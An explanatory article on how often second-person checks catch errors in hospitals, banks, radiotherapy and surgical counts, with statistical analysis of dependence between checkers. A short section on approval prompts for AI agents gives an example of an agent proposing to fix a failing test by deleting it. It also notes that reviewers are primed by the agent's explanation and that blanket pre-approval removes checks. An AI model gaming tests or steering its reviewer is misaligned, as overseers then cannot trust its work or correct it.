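# How often a second person's check catches errors, and what this implies for human review of AI agents

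## What a second check is and what it is for

Second-person verification, or a second check, means that someone other than the person who did a piece of work examines it before or soon after it takes effect. Hospitals use second checks for risky medicines, and banks use them for payments and loans. More recently, organisations have begun to ask people to check what an AI system is about to do on a computer.

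Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, report a typical case from children's wards in the north of England. A nurse shows a colleague a bottle and says it is paracetamol and the dose is 3 ml, and the colleague says yes or no. In a bank, a clerk enters a transfer to a supplier, and the money does not move until an officer has opened, reviewed and approved the entry. Similarly, when a programmer has set an AI system to clean up a project and the system proposes a command that would delete a folder, the software holds the command until the programmer allows or refuses it.

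Supervision is broader than a second check. A supervisor answers for all of a person's work, whereas a second check covers one dose or one payment, and the checker may well be junior to the person who did the work. The two overlap in offices too small to divide the work among several people, where the University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties* requires a detailed supervisory review instead.

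An audit differs from a second check in when it happens and usually in what it examines. In the banking standards that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published in 2024, internal auditors assess whether a bank's controls work and whether staff comply with them, so the second check is one of the things they test. Accountants also separate preventive controls, which act before a decision takes effect, from detective controls, which act afterwards. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) count a second officer's approval of a credit rating as a preventive control. They count a new loan officer's reassessment of files inherited through staff rotation as a detective control.

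A second check can also be just a signature, with no examination behind it. Some hospital staff think of a double check as simply a second signature or a fingerprint scan that lets the work proceed, according to *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation. Even people who take the signature seriously can disagree about what it certifies. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where, under the policy, the second signature was meant to confirm the right patient, drug and pump settings. Nurses in the study's focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. An auditor who saw two signatures in that trust's records could easily conclude that two people had checked the pump.

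### Four purposes

Organisations require a second check for four main reasons: to catch slips, to catch bad judgement, to deter fraud, and to share the blame if something goes wrong. A check can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another, so whether it works depends on what it is for.

A slip happens when someone means to do the right thing but does something else, such as picking up the wrong vial or typing 4,000 instead of 400. To catch a slip, the checker needs something to compare the work with. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. This comparison takes attention but very little thought, and a barcode scanner can also do it.

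A checker can't detect bad judgement by comparing a drug's label with its prescription. If a doctor prescribes an unsuitable drug and the pharmacy supplies it as prescribed, the two will match, and only someone who knows that the drug is unsuitable will object. Pfeiffer and colleagues call this use of one's own knowledge a plausibility review, and they want hospitals to stop calling it checking.

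Suppose a doctor orders 72 mg of paracetamol for a child, and the bottle contains 24 mg per millilitre, so the ordered dose is 3 ml. If the first nurse misreads the bottle and draws up 5 ml, a second nurse who repeats the division will get 3 ml and see the mistake. But if 72 mg is twice what a child of this weight should have, two nurses who divide correctly will both get 3 ml and miss the error. They will miss it whether the doctor reasoned badly or pressed the wrong key, because either way the order looks like any other.

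Sources disagree about whether one check can do both jobs. ISMP wants the second person to match labels and also, in the same check, to ask whether the drug fits the diagnosis and the dose suits the patient. Pfeiffer and colleagues doubt that people can switch so quickly between mechanical comparison and critical thought. They point to an earlier simulation in which a checklist question meant to prompt critical thinking did not help nurses identify errors in clinical decisions. They would give the plausibility review its own time or place, without interruptions. One simulation is weak evidence for redesigning a ward's routine, but it does count against the assumption that adding a question to a checklist will make people think critically.

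Banks also hope that a second check will improve judgement, and Brown and colleagues note that a second officer may improve a lending decision by pooling knowledge. But most financial rules on second checks are mainly meant to prevent fraud by the person who did the work. ACT Wiki's *Four eyes*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, describes the aim as an arrangement in which no employee can both commit and conceal fraud or errors in the usual course of their duties. The University of Edinburgh guidance explains that when two people have to take part, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The Association of Corporate Treasurers adds that fraud is a particular concern because a company can usually correct an error, at some cost, but may never recover money lost to fraud.

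A second check can deter theft even if the checker never finds anything. When an employee decides not to steal because a colleague must approve the payment, there is no caught error to count. A check that makes theft very difficult can still miss mistakes, as when two honest clerks approve a payment to the wrong supplier because both relied on the same mistaken invoice.

Policies are least likely to mention sharing blame as a purpose of second checks, though staff are fairly open about it. ISMP reports that many practitioners see sharing responsibility for the medicine as the main point of a double check, and connects this with their worry about making mistakes themselves. Organisations have a similar motive. On the English wards, Sutherland and colleagues found second checks that were "performative at best", and their interviews suggested that the policy met the organisation's need for control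 more than any concern of the nurses. One nurse responsible for medication safety told them that no law requires two nurses to check oral medicines, but that the children's service had refused an offer to drop the rule. Such a check spreads responsibility between two people whether or not it protects the child.

### Independent and primed checks

In an independent double check, two people each verify the item without knowing what the other found. ISMP gives the example of chemotherapy. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the result with the syringe. In a primed check, the first person tells or shows the checker what to expect. ISMP's example is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that this is 5 units of insulin. The colleague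 has a number in mind before looking, and people tend to see what they expect, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The paracetamol check on the English ward was primed in this way.

Staff do not always share the official view of which kind is better. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

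Independence is also hard to define. Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that the idea fits counting and calculating, where the procedure is clear, but fits plain comparison badly. When counting pills, the second person can count without knowing the first result, write the number down, and only then compare the two. But a person comparing a label with a prescription has to read one of them first, and whatever they read first sets up an expectation about the other. A hospital can make a comparison less suggestive, for instance by having the checker read the digits of a pump setting from right to left, but it cannot make the comparison fully independent. Pfeiffer and colleagues would therefore drop the term "primed check" and have researchers describe what each procedure does to limit confirmation bias.

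The objection is a good one, and it explains why two studies of "independent" checking may have examined quite different activities. The term is still useful for the simple case where one person announces the answer and the other agrees, and Sutherland and colleagues were still using it four years later.

The term "double check" is loose. Pfeiffer and colleagues count comparisons rather than people, so one nurse who compares the drug with the prescription twice has done a double check. Two nurses can also do both comparisons together, with neither working alone at any point. One reads the prescription aloud while the other looks at the label, then the second reads the label aloud while the first looks at the prescription.

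### Maker-checker and the four-eyes principle

Banks have their own terms for a second check. In maker-checker, the everyday form, one person (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) approves or rejects it. The general rule behind it is the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part before an action goes ahead. This rule is also called dual control, although Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* uses that term only for a stricter version, in which both people must be present at the same time.

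The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (1997), a body of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, gave the four-eyes principle international standing when it issued twenty-five core principles for supervising banks. The fourteenth requires each bank to separate the functions of committing the bank to a deal, paying out its money, and keeping its accounts. The term "four eyes" appears in the explanatory text of the consultation draft, which the BIS published that April. Before licensing a bank, supervisors should establish that it will follow this principle, explained there as "segregation of various functions, cross-checking, dual control of assets, double signatures, etc." The same list appears later in the draft as one of three primary areas of internal control, alongside organisational structures and accounting procedures.

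The items on that list differ in purpose. Segregation of functions means that the employee who agrees a deal does not also settle it. Dual control of assets means, for example, that a vault opens only with two keyholders. Both make it hard for one person to act alone, which helps prevent theft but does little about typing mistakes, and neither necessarily involves anyone examining a colleague's work. Cross-checking is a second check in the full sense, but a double signature is one only if the second signer reads the document.

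### Where the practice came from

Hospitals seem to have taken the idea from engineering. Engineers may install two of a critical part so that one keeps working if the other fails, which is called redundancy. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces early accounts of double-checking to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals applied this principle to nurses giving medicines, but cites no document for the date. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021) also traces the practice to engineering redundancy. Both sources put this cautiously, but they agree, so the engineering origin is better supported than the 1960s date.

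According to Westbrook, double-checking spread around the world before anyone had tested in clinical settings whether it reduced errors. Policy and professional habit drove the practice, and many hospitals have since added to their lists of medicines that two nurses must check. People now disagree about whether hospitals should keep requiring double checks.

The international banking rules arose from a different concern, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (1997) traces to the financial crises of early 1995. One of these was the collapse of Barings, a British bank ruined by a trader who was in charge of both making and settling deals. The four-eyes wording remains in the BIS standards of 2024, which list segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. The rulebook of the Central Bank of the UAE repeats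 the list almost word for word.

### AI agents and approval prompts

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Given a question, an agent might search a company's files, run a program, edit a document and send the result to a customer, choosing each step based on what the last one returned.

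With an approval prompt, the software pauses to show a person the action an agent proposes, and runs it only if the person agrees. This is close to maker-checker. An attentive reviewer might catch a slip, such as a command aimed at the wrong folder, or bad judgement, such as a plan to fix a failing test by deleting it. The click also records that a named person agreed, so an approval prompt can shift blame whether or not anyone read the proposed action.

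Many approval prompts are primed checks, because the reviewer decides based on the proposed command, often accompanied by the agent's own explanation of why it is needed. Opening the folder and looking at the files before reading the explanation would be closer to an independent check, but it would take more time per action. Some tools also let the reviewer approve a whole type of action in advance, after which the agent's actions of that type run with no second check.

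## Detection rates: how often clinical second checks catch errors

Published figures for the share of errors that a clinical check catches range from 0% for one kind of error to 100% for another. Some of that spread is real, and some arises because people use "detection rate" for several different quantities.

### Four quantities

Suppose Anna, a nurse, checks 1,000 prepared doses, 50 of which contain an error. She catches 30 of the 50, so her detection rate is 60%. She corrects those and hands all the doses to Ben, who catches 8 of the 20 errors she missed. Together they caught 38 of the 50, so the pair's detection rate is 76%. Ben's marginal catch, the share of Anna's missed errors that he finds, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The yield of his check, the share of his checks that find an error, is 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8%.

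All four numbers describe the same batch of work, and someone could quote any of them as the success rate of double-checking. Simple formulas connect them. If *d* is Anna's detection rate, *m* is Ben's marginal catch and *e* is the share of doses that contain an error, then:

- pair's detection rate = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *m* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76
- yield of the second check = *e* × (1 − *d*) × *m* = 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.008

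Ben could be as good a checker as Anna despite his 40%. If he had worked alone on all 50 errors, he might also have caught 30, made up of the same 8 plus 22 that Anna caught. The errors that reach him are probably harder than average, because a competent colleague has already missed them.

Yield depends heavily on how many errors there are to find. If only 5 doses in 1,000 contained an error, Ben would find fewer than one per 1,000 checks, even if he were just as careful. Yield can therefore be low even when the detection rate is high. ISMP notes that people who rarely find mistakes while checking have questioned whether checks improve safety, but their experience reflects yield rather than detection rate. A low yield does mean more nursing time per error caught. Westbrook estimates that each second check takes six to nine minutes, so at a yield of 0.8% the ward would use roughly 12 to 19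 hours of nursing time for each error Ben caught.

Researchers have paid little attention to what checks find. Before Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) observed double checks in cancer care, no study had recorded what kinds of mismatch such checks find.

### Ways of measuring

A yield is easy to count, but a detection rate requires knowing how many errors were present, including those everybody missed. The surest way to know is to plant the errors, which gives the researcher an exact total and lets every participant look for the same mistakes. But participants usually know they are in an exercise, and the researcher chooses which errors to include and how many, so an experiment full of obvious errors will produce a high rate.

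In direct observation, someone watches real work and compares it with the prescription or another record. The errors and workload are realistic, but observers can miss errors too, and staff may take more care while they are being watched.

Incident reports are usually the easiest source to obtain and the least complete, because a hospital's reporting system holds only the errors that someone noticed and reported. Errors that everyone misses are left out, which makes the check look more effective than it is. Checkers also may not report mistakes they fix at once, which has the opposite effect.

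Radiotherapy allows a comparison of two of these methods on the same kind of check. Before a patient's treatment begins, a medical physicist reviews the computer plan that determines where the radiation goes and how much the patient receives. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of reports of serious near misses at one institution. They found 125 errors that had reached the physicist's review and that the physicist could have detected there. The physicists caught 47 of them, or 38%.

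In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018), eight physicists reviewed six mock patient charts containing 17 planted errors. They had 113 chances to catch an error and caught 67% (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%).

Several causes could explain the gap between 38% and 67%. Physicists may look harder in a simulation than in routine work. In the clinic, they may have corrected some errors without reporting them. The mix of errors also differed, because the researchers planted the errors that scored highest for frequency and severity. These two studies don't show how much each cause contributed, so the clinical rate at that time is uncertain by tens of percentage points.

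### Nurses checking medicines

The most informative experiment on nurses is a randomised simulation trial that Westbrook and colleagues published in March 2026. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two paediatric hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with a single nurse checking and others with an independent double check. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the sets of medicines. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a planted error, and they detected it 72.2% of the time.

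| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

The last column shows the ratio of detection under double-checking to detection under single-checking, after statistical adjustment, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For all nurses together, the raw percentages differ by 17% in relative terms, but the adjusted difference is 11%, and its interval extends almost to zero. If the first nurse in a double check caught as many errors as a nurse working alone, the second nurse's marginal catch would be about one third of the errors the first nurse missed (11.4 of 33.7 percentage points).

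That assumption is doubtful, because some nurses seem to have checked less well when they knew a colleague would follow. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a task. Social loafing would also explain how early-career nurses could catch no more errors with a double check than with a single check, and perhaps slightly fewer, although the interval for this group is wide enough to include a modest gain.

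In an article about the trial, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This seems to contradict the result in the table, but the 10% figure most likely describes detection by individual nurses, not by pairs. To look for social loafing, the researchers compared each nurse's performance alone with the same nurse's performance as first checker. Even if a nurse catches fewer errors when paired, the pair can catch more in total, as pairs did in this trial.

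The double check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, and most of the nurses told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook concludes that hospitals should end the blanket requirement for double checks. Independent double checks cut the share of errors that more experienced nurses missed from about 37% to 18%, so the trial alone doesn't show that such checks are useless. That difference by experience comes from a secondary analysis, though, and needs repeating before a hospital bases a policy on it. The case for dropping the requirement depends more on the extra time and on how seldom wards carry out the check independently, about 1% of the time in Westbrook's earlier observational study.

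An earlier experiment shows how much detection depends on the type of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses in a simulated case of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The trial assigned 21 pairs to double-check the medicines and 22 to use a single check. Seven of the double-checking pairs (33%) caught a planted dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with two of the single-check pairs (9%). All the double-checking pairs caught the other planted error, a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check group.

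Taken at face value, these figures imply that a second check would catch about a quarter of the dosing errors that a single check misses, and all of the vial errors. The groups were small, so if two more pairs had noticed the wrong dose, the 33% would have risen by almost ten points. Four pairs in the single-check group chose to double-check anyway, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to use in planning a ward.

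Having two people present doesn't guarantee that a second check takes place. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of staff from a geriatric department in Lausanne to prepare and give morphine to a mannequin in a room with four planted errors, including a wristband that didn't match the patient's record and a bottle past its expiry date. Between 55% and 63% of pairs noticed each error. The department requires an independent double check for opioids, but the typical pair completed only one of the seven steps the researchers were looking for. The detection rates therefore reflect having two people in the room, and are weak evidence of what a proper second check would have added.

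Reviewers have found little evidence from hospitals, as opposed to simulations. In a systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of those three showed a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, one showed no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. Across the studies that measured it, staff double-checked between 52% and 97% of the doses they gave. No study looked at whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had distinguished independent from primed checks. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show whether double checks work.

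According to PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, ISMP disputed Koyama and colleagues' reading of the evidence because both good-quality studies that measured effectiveness had favoured double-checking. One was an observational study by Härkänen and colleagues in a Finnish hospital, in which double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. The other was the Douglass trial, which had a clear result for the vial and a weaker one for the dose, so the disagreement is apparently over how to count it. ISMP is right that the trial is evidence of improved detection. But the trial measured detection of planted errors in a simulation, and Koyama and colleagues were asking whether double-checking reduces errors on wards. The Finnish study can't settle that question either, because it never defined what it counted as a double check.

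An older review, *Double checking the administration of medicines*, covered articles published up to October 2010 and found only one randomised trial in a real clinical setting. Double-checking reduced error rates in that trial by a statistically significant amount. But a single trial that old is only weak evidence about wards that now use barcode scanners and electronic prescribing.

Leah Konwinski and colleagues studied what happened when a 24-bed paediatric intensive care unit in the United States stopped double-checking high-risk medicines. Their 2024 study, which Westbrook cites as evidence against double-checking, reviewed 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months that included periods with and without double checks. The rate of reported medication events did not differ significantly between the two periods, and neither did deaths or length of stay. A double check took 9.7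 minutes on average and a single check 1.94 minutes. By the end, 94% of the nurses favoured single-checking, up from 59% during the double-check phase.

This study's weakness is that it relies on reported events, which were very rare (the interval for the rate runs from two to eight per 10,000 doses). A second nurse may see errors that the first nurse misses, so once the unit stopped requiring one, some errors may have gone unnoticed and therefore unreported. The true error rate could have risen while the reported rate stayed level. Deaths and length of stay don't depend on reporting, but most medication errors affect neither. The study makes a large increase in serious harm unlikely, but it can't show that the number of errors stayed the same.

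Stronger evidence may come from Britain, where a feasibility study listed in ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies, received ethics approval in June 2026. It will try out a structured way of moving wards from routine double-checking to single-checking, in preparation for a main trial.

### The 95% figure from pharmacies

ISMP states that studies have shown independent double checks detecting up to 95% of errors, and calculates that a double check can therefore reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the second person finds 95% of the errors remaining after the first person's work.

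Two studies of pharmacy work found that a second check caught 95% of errors. Campbell and colleagues (1998) tracked dispensing errors with statistical control charts and reported that an independent double check lowered the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. Grasha and colleagues (2001) planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. In their experiment, neither workload nor time into a shift affected the detection rate.

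Pharmacy is a favourable setting for a check because the checker has the finished product and the order side by side and mostly has to compare them. Even so, other pharmacists have done less well. Jennifer Cina and colleagues (2006) directly observed a hospital pharmacy for seven months. Of the 140,755 doses that the pharmacy filled, 5,075 (3.6%) contained an error, and the pharmacist's routine check caught 4,016 of these, or 79%. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises the study in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*.

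That study is large enough to show both detection and yield in real work. The pharmacists found errors in about 2.9% of doses, which is their yield. Their 79% detection rate is a marginal catch, because they were checking doses that someone else had already filled. If ISMP had used 79% in its example, the error rate would have fallen from 10% to 2.1%, leaving about four times as many errors as ISMP calculated. Of the 1,059 errors the pharmacists missed, 249 could have harmed a patient, and two of those were life-threatening.

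ISMP's table of studies also includes a figure of 4.2%, from a separate part of Grasha's work in which pharmacists randomly checked about 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting collection. This appears to be the yield (the share of prescriptions in which they found an error), but someone skimming the table could easily mistake it for a very low detection rate (the share of errors they caught).

The words "up to" matter in ISMP's claim because the same table also includes 58% for a study of drug errors in anaesthesia, the figures from Douglass, and a checklist experiment whose lower result was 15%. A hospital that expects bedside nurses to catch 95% of errors is assuming they will match the best pharmacy results.

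### Radiotherapy plans

Other radiotherapy studies give rates in the same broad range as the mock charts. According to *Development and validation of a checklist*, a study of automatically generated plans, Ford and colleagues found that the physicist's review alone caught 63% of errors. Combining it with the doctor's review, the therapists' review and a measurement of the radiation beam raised the total to 97%. Each of these added steps checks something different, so 97% isn't an estimate of what a second physicist would achieve.

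Doctors also review each other's plans in weekly meetings called chart rounds. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln, Kelly and their colleagues slipped plans with simulated errors into the real meetings. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. They were doing their normal work under normal time pressure, which addresses the main objection to simulations. The result is therefore probably a better guide to everyday peer review than a test using mock charts would be.

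Most of these studies give little information on false alarms, and a detection rate can mislead without it. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested how well five physicists reviewed prostate cancer plans from an AI-based system. A person enters the prescribed dose and the margin, a rim of extra tissue around the target that allows for movement and inaccuracy, and the system then outlines the organs and creates the plan. The researchers deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both in five of the 20 cases.

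The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never objected to a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Two never commented on margins, so they missed every margin error. The other three caught every wrong margin but also rejected many correct ones. One accepted only 13% of the correct margins, and the best accepted 63%. A high detection rate alone doesn't make a reviewer useful, since someone who rejected every plan would catch every error. Five physicists from one institution is a small sample, but the margin results are so poor that a larger study would be unlikely to find that physicists check margins well.

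Noticing an error doesn't always stop it either. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists reviewed patient scans, some with planted errors. Four caught every error. The fifth pointed out all the errors aloud and understood the danger, but was distracted and approved every scan anyway. The researchers gave this therapist a score of 33%, though if they had measured only whether errors were noticed, they might have recorded 100%.

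### Surgical counts

Before surgeons close a patient, staff, usually two people, count the sponges, needles and instruments. If the total doesn't match the earlier count, they search for the missing item. *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* (Hariharan and Lobo, 2013) reviews several attempts to measure how well this works.

Egorova and colleagues analysed four years of records covering 153,263 operations. Staff reported a mismatch in the count in about 1 operation in 145. The count had shown a mismatch for 17 of the 22 items that surgeons were known to have left inside patients, a detection rate of 77%. But only 1.6% of mismatches involved an item left in a patient, so there were about 60 false alarms for every real one. The count gave a correct warning in roughly one operation in 9,000.

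The 77% may well be too high, because a retained sponge can go years without causing symptoms and so be missing from the records. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, looked for such cases by routinely X-raying patients after operations on body cavities. Between 2003 and 2006 it identified 34 retained items. The X-rays found 20 of them, and in all 20 cases the staff had recorded the count as correct. *Retained surgical sponges*, an analysis of 319 reports from 2012 to 2017, also suggests that the 77% is too high. Staff had done a count in 247 of the cases and recorded it as correct in 199 of those (81%).

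When a count works, someone finds the sponge before the surgeon finishes, so there is no retained sponge to report. A collection of retained sponges therefore consists mostly of the count's failures, and we can't use it to work out how many sponges counts catch or to conclude that counting misses 81% of them.

Hariharan and Lobo report that Greenberg and colleagues saw some of those successes when they watched 148 operations and recorded 29 mismatches in 19 of them. About 17 were misplaced items, any of which could have ended up inside a patient, and the rest were arithmetic mistakes. About one operation in eight had a mismatch, compared with one in 145 in Egorova's data. The hospitals and definitions differed, but staff presumably also resolve many mismatches within minutes and never report them. Reports alone would therefore miss much of what counting catches.

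### Why the figures differ so widely

In the Douglass trial alone, nurses checking singly caught 9% of doses that were wrong for the patient's weight, while pairs of nurses caught 100% of wrong vials. The nurses had similar training and worked on the same simulated case, so differences between hospitals or professions can't explain the gap. Some of the gap comes from the second nurse, but even the pairs caught the wrong vial three times as often as the wrong dose.

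Gopan's mock charts show the same effect with the number of checkers held constant. The physicists caught 92% of cases where the planned dose differed from the prescribed dose. None noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, although so few reviews included this error that the true detection rate could be as high as 39%. A reviewer can see a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but a plan built on the wrong scan can look consistent, so the reviewer has to think to question the scan. The weight-based dose error in the Douglass trial was similar, because the nurses had to work out the right dose before they could see the error.

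An average detection rate depends on the mix of errors, because checks catch some types much more often than others. Suppose that a ward's double checks catch every wrong vial and a third of wrong doses, as in the Douglass trial. If 80% of the ward's errors are wrong vials and the rest are wrong doses, its overall detection rate will be about 87%. If those proportions are reversed, the rate will be about 47%, even though the nurses check in the same way. A published rate may therefore be a poor guide for a hospital with a different mix of errors.

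Which professionals catch more also depends on the error. In Lausanne, 75% of the pairs of doctors noticed that the patient had a recorded allergy to opioids, compared with 47% of the pairs made up of nurses and healthcare assistants. But 69% of the nursing pairs noticed the expired bottle, compared with 46% of the pairs of doctors. Hannou and colleagues didn't test mixed pairs of doctors and nurses, so it's unknown whether such pairs would catch more of both errors.

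## Independence: why two checks catch less than the arithmetic promises

In the 2026 simulation trial, nurses who checked alone missed about a third of the planted errors. If a second nurse also missed a third of what the first missed, the pair would miss about one error in nine. But the trial's pairs, who did independent double checks, missed more than one in five.

Two checks can be procedurally or statistically independent. Procedural independence means that neither checker learns what the other found before finishing. Statistical independence means that knowing one checker missed an error gives no clue to whether the other missed it too. A hospital can get procedural independence by enforcing a rule, but statistical independence also depends on the errors themselves. If two nurses in separate rooms read copies of the same smudged label, on which a 3 looks like an 8, both will probably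 read 8.

### The product rule

When two checkers' misses are statistically independent, we can multiply their miss rates. If the first checker misses a share *p* of the errors and the second misses a share *q*, then:

- share of errors that both miss = *p* × *q*
- pair's detection rate = 1 − *p* × *q*

ISMP in effect relied on the same rule for its figure of a cut from 10% to 0.5%.

Single nurses in the 2026 trial missed 33.7% of errors, so the product rule predicts that pairs would miss 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337) and catch 88.6%. Pairs actually caught 77.7%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even at 60.9%, the bottom of the 95% interval for single nurses' detection rate, the rule predicts that pairs would catch 84.7%, which is above the 81.9% upper limit of the interval for pairs.

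In the smaller Douglass trial, by contrast, double checks caught more errors than the product rule predicts. From the trial's single-check results, the rule predicts that a double check would catch 17% of wrong doses and 79% of wrong vials. The double-checking pairs caught 33% and 100%. But if four, instead of two, of the 22 pairs in the single-check group had caught the wrong dose, the rule would also have predicted 33% for wrong doses. The trial was too small to show whether the nurses' misses were independent.

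### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident need to know how often a second operator will catch the first one's mistake, but they rarely have data on it. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave them a way to estimate it that became known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. They consider one person who does a task and another, equally error-prone, who checks it. If the two were independent, the chance of an uncaught error would be the square of one person's error rate, but they call such independence "most unusual".

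THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for how likely the second person is to fail if the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas from the handbook's final edition, published in 1983. In the table, *q* is the second checker's usual miss rate, and the last two columns show the result of each formula for the single-check miss rate from the 2026 trial.

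| Level of dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | With *q* = 33.7% | Pair's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *q* | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*q*) / 20 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*q*) / 7 | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + *q*) / 2 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

The three middle formulas raise the miss rate from its usual value toward 100%, by a twentieth of the difference for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high.

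An analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann say dependence rises when two tasks are close in time and place, and when two people are alike in status, training and responsibility. They advise an analyst who can't decide between two levels to use the higher one. For routine checks by one person after another, they recommend high dependence and give no credit for a third checker. Two nurses from the same ward, checking the same syringe within minutes of each other, would probably also count as highly dependent.

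High dependence predicts that pairs would miss 22.5% of errors, almost exactly the 22.3% they missed in the trial. This comparison is calculated from the trial's published percentages and is not one of its findings, and there are good reasons to give it little weight.

The nurses' overall results match the formula for high dependence, but the match disappears when we separate them by experience. Experienced nurses missed 36.8% of errors alone and 17.5% in a double check, which is close to the 16.9% predicted by the formula for moderate dependence and well below the 25.2% predicted for high dependence. Early-career nurses missed 27.0% alone and 33.0% in a double check. Dependence can't explain that increase, because if both nurses check as well as they would alone, the pair can't miss more errors than one of them would. Either the early-career nurses checked less carefully in pairs, or the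 difference was due to chance, which is possible because the intervals are wide.

Reduced effort could also explain the whole gap, even if the nurses' misses were unrelated. If each nurse in a pair caught about 53% of errors, compared with 66% when checking alone, the pair would catch 77.7%. If only the first nurse reduced her effort, she would have to catch about 34%, roughly half her usual rate, for the pair to catch the same share. In the trial, early-career nurses caught about a fifth fewer errors as first checkers than alone, so reduced effort by the first checker probably explains only part of the gap.

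The formulas also have weak support, although analysts have applied them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann called the values interim and chose them because they gave believable answers. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for them.

Yang and Park estimated dependence from records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they calculated how far the second action's failure rate rose from its independent value towards 100% when the first action failed. The results ranged from 20% to 100%. On the same scale, THERP's high level of dependence is 50%, and the pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial come out at 49%. Each estimate rests on only one or two sessions in which both actions failed, and the study concerns successive actions in a procedure, not one person checking another. It is therefore a weak guide to how dependent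 two checkers are, but the range of results makes it less likely that one fixed value could suit every task.

THERP is still useful as a warning of how wrong the product rule can be. When the second checker's usual miss rate, *q*, is small, the high-dependence formula gives that checker about a 50% chance of missing an error the first one missed. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors, the product rule predicts that together they will miss 1 in 10,000, while the high-dependence formula predicts about 1 in 200. The better the individual checkers are, the more the product rule can overstate what a second one adds.

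### Errors that are hard for everyone

Two checkers can be dependent even if they never meet and both try equally hard, because some errors are harder to see than others.

Suppose that half of a ward's errors are easy, and any nurse catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard, and any nurse catches 20%. A nurse working alone will catch 57.5% overall. The product rule predicts that two such nurses will catch 81.9%, since 0.425 × 0.425 is 0.181. To get the true figure, we have to apply the rule to each kind of error separately:

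- easy errors missed by both: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025
- hard errors missed by both: 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64
- average of the two: 0.321

The pair therefore catches 67.9% of errors, 14 percentage points below the prediction, even though the two nurses' misses are independent within each kind of error.

Out of 100 errors, the first nurse misses 2.5 of the 50 easy ones and 40 of the 50 hard ones, so almost everything left for the second nurse is hard. The second nurse catches about 10 of the remaining 42.5, or 24%, although the two are equally good checkers. A third nurse would bring the total caught to 74.4%, compared with the 92.3% that the product rule gives.

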